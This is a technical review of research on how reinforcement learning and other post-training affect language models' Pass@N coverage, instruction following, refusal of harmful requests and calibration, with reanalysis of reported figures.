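Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* that post-training lowered Qwen3-8B's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 56.5% to 47.4%. Fine-tuning the model on invented news articles then raised the score to 53.9%, although the articles did not teach those tasks. Post-training had apparently suppressed an ability that the model still had.

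Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In the four models they studied, the test scores that had risen most in post-training tended to fall most in fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98. One exception was Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, which fell from 47.4% to 34.7% in post-training and then to 26.9% after fine-tuning on the news articles.

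### What Pass@N shows about reinforcement learning

Pass@N is also central to a debate about whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions trained by RL on mathematics. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

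RL can raise a model's accuracy in one attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. RL raises the 20% to 90% and lowers the 1% to zero. Average accuracy in one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the RL model only one.

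Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. One objection is that the base model might reach some final answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the figures were five of six and four of six. Luck seems to explain few of these successes, although the samples are small.

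Yue and colleagues included no worked examples in the base models' prompts, and without examples these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Some of the RL models' advantage when each model gets one attempt may therefore come from better-formed answers.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and found changes in both directions. The table compares Qwen3-14B-Base with a version of it trained by RL on mathematics alone.

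| Test | Start, Pass@1 | RL, Pass@1 | Start, Pass@1024 | RL, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME24 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME25 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| BoxNet (moving boxes to targets) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The fall on GPQA-Diamond is weak evidence of lost knowledge. The questions have four options, so a random guesser would score 99% on Pass@16. The starting model scored 91.1% and the RL model 84.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the test mainly measures how much a model varies its answers. The RL model probably repeats the same wrong answer more often.

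The AIME results depend on very few questions. On AIME24, the RL model never solved two problems that the starting model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one three times and the other once. On AIME25, the RL model solved two problems that the starting model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.5 for each). A model that never solves a problem in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

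BoxNet is better evidence that coverage can grow. After RL on mathematics, Gemma's Pass@1024 on this test rose from 16% to 30%, even though its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It solved 14 new problems and still solved every problem it had solved before, which would be very unlikely by chance. On one of the new problems, it went from zero successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. In a pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, both plans were in valid form but the starting model's moved only one of the three boxes, so formatting doesn't explain this case.

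Even a change this large need not involve a wholly new skill. If a plan requires ten correct choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it got each one right 97% of the time, it would succeed in 74% of attempts. Cheng and colleagues likewise show mathematically that favouring some existing strategies over others can widen or narrow coverage.

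Coverage can also shrink on problems that the starting model solved often. On one programming problem, Qwen3-14B-Base succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The version trained on both mathematics and code never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. The drop is far too large to be sampling noise, but it may still reflect a changed habit rather than a lost ability. Telling the model to use a faster method, such as sorting the numbers first, would help show whether it can still write a fast enough program.

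How results are averaged can determine whether coverage appears to grow or shrink. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after RL on five mathematics tests, with 256 attempts per problem. Averaged across the tests, 6.3% of problems were solved only by the base model and 5.4% only by the RL model, which suggests a small loss. But this average gives a 30-question AIME test the same weight as the 500 questions of MATH500. When each problem counts equally, the RL model lost 13 problems and gained 17.

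Longer training may matter too. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which prolonged RL widened coverage, and work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer could change the comparison. The effect of RL on coverage therefore depends on the model, the training and the test, and a fall in Pass@N does not by itself show that a model has lost an ability.

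### When a changed habit is still a loss

Most users send one prompt and rely on the first answer. For them, a model that starts repeating its tool calls has become worse even if the first call is correct, because their software may carry out every call. A model that answers a reading question in 8 words instead of 48 has become more useful, even if it understands the passage no better.

How useful a hidden ability is to users depends on what it takes to bring it out. If one extra sentence in the prompt is enough, a developer can add that sentence for everyone. If the model needs retraining, people who use it through a company's website usually can't do that. If the model needs hundreds of attempts, users also need a way to recognise the right answer, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

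A developer who has trained a model to withhold dangerous information has the opposite concern, because an ability that a few training examples can restore is still a risk. Researchers can address both concerns by testing the model before and after training, both under normal conditions and with the best elicitation they can find, and reporting the change in each case.

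## Instruction following and refusal after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics usually rewards only the final answer, so any change in how well a model follows instructions or refuses harmful requests is a side effect. Instruction following clearly gets worse under some training recipes, but developers can reverse much of the decline. There is less evidence on refusal, and it is more mixed.

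### The MathIF benchmark

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. It has 420 problems, from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME competitions. Each comes with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing exactly three bullet points, answering in Chinese or ending with a given phrase. Strict compliance is the share of problems on which the model satisfies every constraint, whether or not its answer is right.

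None of the 23 reasoning models tested did well. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed instructions on 50.7% of problems, and the worst, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on 7.6%. Compliance also fell as the mathematics got harder. Qwen3-32B dropped from 73.3% on school problems to 18.3% on AIME problems.

Across the 23 models that Fu and colleagues scored, those that solve more problems without constraints also tend to have higher strict compliance, with a correlation of about +0.77. This is at odds with their conclusion that models which reason better often follow instructions less well, and it gives no support to a general conflict between the two abilities. It doesn't show that reasoning training helps, though, because the models differ in size and developer.

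They also point out that few answers are both correct and compliant, and infer that models sacrifice one aim for the other. But few answers would be both even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and complied on 28%. If the two were unrelated, about 9% of its answers would be both correct and compliant, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

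### Training runs from the same starting model

The better evidence comes from models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves. They ran RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 18,000 correct solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with mathematics scores averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Strict compliance | Problems out of 420 | Mathematics |
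|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 67 | 13.59% |
| SFT | 7.86% | 33 | 23.10% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.62% | 32 | 32.82% |
| RL alone | 10.48% | 44 | 28.39% |
| RL with a format reward | 14.52% | 61 | 24.80% |

Both main losses are probably real. After RL alone, the model complied on 23 fewer problems. Even if the models before and after RL had complied on entirely different problems, the standard error of that change would be about 10.5 problems, so the drop would still be statistically significant. However, it was measured on a single training run.

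The losses in the other three starting models are much weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 42 problems to 33 after SFT and 40 after RL. The two Qwen2.5-Math models started at 39 and 41 and ended between 30 and 36. If a tenth of the answers changed, a drop would have to reach about 13 problems to be significant, and none of these drops is that large. Every score fell, which suggests a small effect at most.

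After SFT, all four models complied on 33 or 34 problems, regardless of their scores before it. A model can satisfy some constraints by accident, for instance by happening not to use a forbidden word, so 33 or 34 may be roughly the score of a model that ignores the constraints. If so, SFT removed nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's deliberate compliance, and the smaller models had hardly any to begin with.

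The last row of the table shows what happened when Fu and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for using special markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. The model complied on only six fewer problems than before training, and its mathematics score still rose by 11 points. The drop in compliance may have been small because the markers let a program check the answer alone. Without them, a comma in the working could break a rule against commas. The mathematics gain was smaller than without the format reward, so the reward may have limited the improvement in mathematics.

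All four starting models were raw base models, which had never learned to follow instructions reliably. Fu and colleagues instead compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models built from them. IFEval scores fell from 90.4% to 78.7% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, from 81.0% to 58.0% for s1-32B, and from 80.0% to 57.1% for OlympicCoder-32B. These scores are all well above the floor, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the training recipe or the scoring. LIMO has the same starting model as s1-32B and also learned from a small set of long solutions, yet Huan and colleagues found that it lost only about three points.

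### Length of reasoning and distance from the instruction

Reasoning training also makes models write more before they answer. This could make them worse at following instructions, because a long chain of reasoning gives them more chances to drift off task and puts more text between the instruction and the answer.

Fu and colleagues found lower compliance in answers with longer reasoning, but models reason longer on harder problems, so difficulty could explain this. To test length more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue. As they raised the number of additions from two to eight, the model satisfied fewer constraints on school problems. Longer reasoning therefore reduced compliance without any further training, although forcing a model to continue after it has finished is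 unlike ordinary long reasoning.

They also gave the same model more RL with different limits on answer length. Answers over the limit received no reward.

| Longest answer allowed in RL | Strict compliance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

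The scores reported by Fu and colleagues show a less regular trade-off between compliance and mathematics than the steady one they describe. With answers limited to 4,000 tokens, the model's mathematics score rose by almost four points, and it complied on one fewer problem. Raising the limit to 8,000 tokens reduced compliance by another 11 problems and brought no further gain in mathematics. Allowing longer answers may therefore harm compliance, but this model could also improve at mathematics without a measurable loss of compliance.

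To test the effect of distance, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 problems, while its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model had evidently not lost the ability to follow many of the constraints it had been breaking. However, repeating the constraint also emphasized it, and stating it twice at the start would separate this effect from that of distance. Inserting an irrelevant sentence at the end would show whether correctness fell because of the constraint or because of the interruption. Repetition is also not a reliable remedy. In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, it raised the share of constraints satisfied only from 32.3% to 33.1%, while correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

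### Reasoning on and off in the same model

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' direct answers with their answers when asked to reason step by step first. Of the 13 models with listed IFEval scores, 12 did worse when they reasoned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest drop, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points. These figures measure the effect of prompting models to reason, not of reasoning training.

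Li and colleagues read the answers that changed. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording, such as using the letter q six times. Reasoning hurt when a model planned the content but missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next. When models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words of the constraint while writing the answer. That fits the distance explanation, although the measurement alone doesn't show that reduced attention caused the failures.

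Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. In five Qwen3 models, switching it on lowered IFEval scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points, and none of these drops is significant on its own. In four Hunyuan models, scores stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points. Although these average changes were small, between 10% and 24% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse.

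Reasoning helped models meet constraints that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of a text, but hurt their performance on precision constraints, where one stray word or comma means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the contrast is partly circular for those models. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four showed the same pattern, with gains of 11 to 20 points on planning and losses of 5 to 10 on precision. Much of Qwen3's loss on precision came from changes in the length of the final answer. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about two.

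These results also cast doubt on Huan and colleagues' finding that thinking mode more than halved Qwen3-14B's IFEval score. Senthil Kumar deleted the reasoning before scoring and found a drop of less than one point in the same model, so the larger drop probably came from how the answers were extracted or cut off. Part of the IFEval loss after SFT in the mathematics-only runs may have the same cause.

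Reasoning before answering need not harm instruction following much, at least in models trained for both. Fu and colleagues found drops of 12 to 23 points in the reasoning models they compared. Training is the more likely cause, because the drops are too large for reasoning alone to explain, unless scoring also inflated them.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user may also want to control how a model reasons, for example to keep costs down or to read the reasoning in their own language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open reasoning models follow such instructions, using 300 questions and six kinds of instruction. The models followed 57.3% of instructions that applied to the main response but only 15.6% of those that applied to the reasoning. No model wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals when told to.

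These models mostly never learned the skill that ReasonIF measures. There is no score from before reasoning training to show a loss, and training that rewards only final answers gives a model no incentive to learn the skill. Even the low scores slightly overstate the models' ability, because Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that a model that ignored it would still comply about 20% of the time.

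Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of compliant reasoning raised compliance from 11% to 27% but lowered accuracy on the questions from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. A different training method nearly avoids this apparent trade-off.

### How far training can remove the trade-off

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, change as little of the model's reasoning as possible. Qwen3-32B first writes an answer. An editor, either a program or another language model, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces a word or two. The model continues from there, and the editor corrects the next mistake, until the whole text complies. The model then trains only on the corrected tokens, with a KL penalty that keeps its predictions for the other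 tokens close to those of the original model.

The table compares this method with other ways of teaching the same skill. IMO-AnswerBench is a set of 400 olympiad problems that none of the methods used for training, and the models solved them without any instruction about their reasoning.

| Training | Compliance on ReasonIF | Compliance with new kinds of instruction | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
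| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's complete answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| RL with a reward for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Minimal edits, prepared once | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Minimal edits, renewed during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Imitating another model's reasoning lowered the mathematics score by 18 points, while the renewed edits lowered it by about two, which is within the variation between training runs. Most of the loss therefore came from replacing the model's own way of reasoning rather than from teaching it to follow instructions. With the renewed edits, the model complied almost perfectly with the six kinds of instruction used in training but only 34% of the time with new kinds, so much of that gain did not carry over.

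Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used RL to improve instruction following in final answers. A program checked constraints such as valid JSON. For constraints that a program can't check, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small classifier on the model's own answers, using answers written with the constraint in the prompt as good examples and answers written without it as bad ones. They also mixed in about 6,400 mathematics and science questions to protect the model's reasoning.

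DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval and from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. Its average on six reasoning tests stayed at 52.0%, because gains on other tests offset small falls in competition mathematics, from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME24 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME25. A ten-point gain in instruction following with such small losses is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between instruction following and reasoning.

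Some remedies mostly raise scores on tests that resemble the training. In *LIFT* (2026), RL on a common set of checkable constraints raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFBench, a test with similar constraints, from 27% to 43%. But its scores fell on ComplexBench and on AdvancedIF, which uses more complex instructions. So a better score on checkable constraints may not mean a general gain in instruction following.

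More recent models can combine strong reasoning with high scores on these tests. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe that adds RL for instruction following after RL for reasoning and coding. The added stage raised IFEval by 4.0 points to 94.5% and IFBench by 14.0 points to 77.8%. It also raised AdvancedIF by 17.4 points to 62.9%, so the gain went beyond simple constraints. GPQA, the graduate science test, rose by 3.2 points, and AIME25 fell by 1.2. The instruction-following stage worked better after reasoning training than directly after SFT, perhaps because a model must reason about complex instructions to satisfy them all. IFEval is now close to its ceiling for such models, so the harder tests are more informative.

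If a little extra training restores instruction following and leaves mathematics almost unchanged, one model can have both abilities. The original loss then happened because the reward didn't score instruction following. Such a loss is weak evidence that the gain in mathematics was narrow, since the gain remains after the extra training. The extra training doesn't make the gain general, either. It also works only for behaviour that developers have thought to test and know how to score, so a similar loss elsewhere could go unnoticed.

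### Refusal in reasoning models

Refusal is harder to measure because a model can score well by refusing everything or by failing to answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a final answer to only 64% of the harmful requests in the AILuminate benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting every missing answer as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the model would not have refused any more requests.

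The first test compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In all four, the share of unsafe final answers was higher with reasoning on. The largest increase was 9.1 percentage points, to 40.8%, in the model with 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest was 1.7 points, to 20.0%, in the model with 8 billion, and it was not quite statistically significant. A second measure, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, rose by 5 to 13 points. That increase is harder to interpret because visible reasoning adds a second part of the response that can be judged unsafe.

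Like the IFEval comparisons, these show the effect of reasoning before an answer, not the effect of training. To study the effect of training, Latif and colleagues tested released versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B. The table shows the percentage of final answers that another language model judged unsafe.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
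| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Base model after RL on mathematics only | 35.1 | 39.2 |

The reasoning version, Think, gave more unsafe answers than Instruct, but a gap already existed after SFT, and later training narrowed it. The two versions also had different training data. The mathematics-only version is the closest to a clean test of reasoning training. Its unsafe-answer rate fell by about four points on one benchmark and rose by about four on the other, so it shows no consistent effect. According to the paper's abstract, more reasoning raised the unsafe rate in all cases, but on SORRY-Bench, four of the five versions trained by RL directly from the base model were safer than the base model.

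Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, conclude instead that RL with checkable rewards can improve reasoning and keep a model safe. They base this partly on a mathematical argument about RL with a KL penalty of strength β. The best possible policy multiplies the probability of each kind of response by exp(g/β), where g is that response's chance of success, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Safety therefore changes only if a response's chance of success is related to how safe it is.

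Suppose a model gives two kinds of response equally often, β is 1, and only the first kind succeeds. Training raises the first kind's share from 50% to 73%. If 90% of each kind is safe, the overall share of safe responses stays at 90%. If 80% of the first kind and all of the second are safe, the overall share falls from 90% to about 85%.

Mathematics training could affect refusal because a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. If training could instead adjust the responses to each prompt separately, as assumed in the argument, the model's responses to harmful requests would not change, because those requests have no mathematical answer to check.

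Their experiments therefore matter more than the theory. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts and report that safety held steady or improved. But they trained their own models on school mathematics and stopped early, which would limit any side effects. Cheng and colleagues trained on harder problems, and their Qwen model got clearly worse on both refusal tests, while Gemma hardly changed. RL on mathematics can evidently weaken refusal, but doesn't always.

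### Restoring safety and making it last

Latif and colleagues also tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer, since it gave more unsafe responses than the Qwen model it came from (15.4% against 10.5%). Their method makes small random changes to the weights, keeps more of the changes that improve a safety score, and pulls the model back towards its starting weights. After training on only 30 prompts, half of them harmless, the model's rate of unsafe responses fell to 9.9%, and its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%. They ran the training once and did not test whether the model now refused more harmless requests.

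The method used to restore safety after reasoning training may affect how much reasoning ability a model loses. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), SFT on safety examples lowered a reasoning model's GPQA score from 49.2% to 47.5%, while RL for safety left it at 49.7%. The test has only 198 questions, so the drop after SFT is about three questions.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether safety training survives later training. The study used direct preference optimization to train four models, first to act safely and then to be more helpful. The tasks came from ToolEmu, which simulates software tools. Most of its requests are legitimate but risky, such as one to raise a patient's dose of a medicine by an unspecified amount. A safe model asks for the missing figure instead of guessing.

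Plaut measures persistence as

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that the second stage undid none of the safety training, and 0 means that it undid all of it. The average was 0.84. In the reverse order, the safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. None of the training produced models that were both clearly safer and more helpful than before, even when it rewarded both.

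This result is compatible with the losses that Latif and colleagues found, because Plaut studied careful action rather than refusal, and the later training taught helpfulness rather than mathematics. A direct test would start with a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, train it by RL on mathematics alone, and score it on harmful and harmless requests, with reasoning on and off.

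## Calibration and willingness to abstain after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning (RL) that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. It could therefore make a model overconfident, or lead it to answer questions it should leave open. Researchers have found both effects, but their results on confidence depend heavily on how they measure it.

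### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

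ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score compares confidence with correctness for each answer separately. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
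|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

The ECE is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225.

If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would have been zero, because six of the ten were right. But its confidence would no longer have helped anyone decide which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness of ECE. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. The ten answers in the table have an AUROC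 of 0.71, which would fall to 0.5 if they all had the same confidence.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens doesn't work for long solutions, since 1,000 tokens at 99% each give a product of 0.004%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) averaged the probabilities of only the tokens in the final answer. This estimate was badly overconfident, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 100% whether or not it is correct.

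Another method is to sample many answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. If 15 out of 20 samples give the same answer, the confidence in it is 75%. This takes more computation, and a model that always makes the same mistake will get a high confidence score for a wrong answer.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to state a number. This works even when researchers have no access to the model's probabilities, but the number depends on the prompt and on how the model has learned to talk about confidence. Training can change one measure of confidence without changing the others, so researchers should specify which one they used when they make a claim about calibration.

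### How accuracy alone changes calibration error

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If training raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.40 to 0.20, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a harder test, the same model would look worse calibrated because its accuracy would fall while its confidence stayed at 90%.

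The cleanest way to control for changes in accuracy is to use an off-target test on which accuracy hardly changed. If there isn't one, researchers can report average confidence and accuracy separately, or compare the model's confidence before and after training on questions it got wrong both times. AUROC also helps because it doesn't change when every confidence score rises or falls by the same amount.

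### Calibration before and after RL

Concern about calibration predates reasoning training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, among other work, for the finding that pretrained models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that post-training makes them much less so. The post-training in that earlier work taught models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, so the finding doesn't show how RL on mathematics affects calibration.

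In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used RL on competition problems to train Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. They report that its positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE counts only the bins in which confidence is higher than accuracy, and is meant to show overconfidence that a gain in accuracy would hide. The paper's text presents these figures as results on AIME 2024, but its detailed scores show that they are averages over five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

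That test has only 30 problems. A perfectly calibrated model that was 50% confident in every answer would have an ECE of about 0.07 on it by chance, so a rise of 0.074 means little. PCE also rose on the other four tests, which is better evidence, although it comes from a single training run.

The results differ on the study's other measures. The averages in the table are calculated from the individual scores on the five tests. Two of them differ from the printed averages, which are 0.248 for token-based ECE after RL and 0.796 for token-based AUROC before RL.

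| Measure | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, as expected when accuracy rises by 11 points. PCE fell for stated confidence and rose only when based on token probabilities, which is the rise Ma and colleagues emphasise.

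The PCE figure also conflicts with the published formula. PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet after RL PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.263. Perhaps Ma and colleagues divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total. If so, PCE could rise without any answer becoming more overconfident. Suppose half of a model's answers have 95% confidence and 50% accuracy, and the other half have 65% confidence and 55% accuracy. PCE calculated this way would be 0.275, the average gap. If accuracy in the second half rose to 70%, those answers would no longer be overconfident, so PCE would exclude them and rise to 0.45.

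The drop in AUROC for stated confidence is more convincing evidence of harm. AUROC fell on all five tests, to an average of 0.532, which means the model's stated confidence after training had almost nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Its stated confidence was not a good guide before training either.

Damani and colleagues used RL to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. On six other tests, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The worse calibration is therefore not a by-product of a change in accuracy.

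After RL, ECE and the Brier score on these six tests were both 0.46, equal to the share of wrong answers, and AUROC was exactly 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get these scores. If nearly all the model's calibration error before RL was overconfidence, its average confidence must already have been around 93%. RL therefore seems to have removed what little variation in confidence was left.

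Part of this loss may come from how the model was prompted. When Damani and colleagues asked the trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, its ECE on the six tests fell to 0.39, about the same as before training. The comparison is not quite fair unless the base model received the same prompt.

### Evidence that reasoning models express confidence better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because the paper lists identical scores for two of the six models, probably due to a copying error.

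Higher accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models are better calibrated. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an accuracy of 71.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. DeepSeek's reasoning version, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was about as accurate, at 72.7%, but its ECE was 0.042. The instruction-tuned model put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence bins, while the reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still better calibrated, and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

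Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the models considering alternatives and checking their answers, which gives them evidence about whether they are right. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and got worse when the researchers removed the checks and alternatives from it. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way.

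These findings are compatible with the losses after RL. Yoon and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one, which doesn't isolate the effect of RL. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned by imitating a larger model's long solutions. They did test one model before and after RL, because OR1-Preview is R1-Distill-Qwen with further RL. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.052 and AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.795. RL therefore hardly changed calibration on that test, and the improvement over the instruction-tuned model came before RL. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA wrote only 92 tokens per question on average, which leaves little room for checking. Long reasoning can therefore make confidence more accurate, even though a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage this.

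### Why a correct-or-not reward leaves confidence untrained

When a reward depends only on correctness, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model states 55% confidence or 100%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, describe this reward as indifferent to confidence. Training can still change the stated confidence, because it depends on the same weights as the answer, but nothing corrects that confidence when it is inaccurate.

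The reward in RL pushes up token probabilities and agreement between samples. Suppose that on some type of question a model gives its best guess 40% of the time and two other answers 30% of the time each, and that these match each answer's chance of being right. Its expected accuracy is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%. Always giving its best guess would raise its accuracy to 40%, so RL favours this. But its samples would then always agree, making the model look 100% confident in an answer that is right only 40% of the time.

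### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani and colleagues add a penalty for badly chosen confidence. The model states a confidence c after its answer, and the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

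E[R] = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

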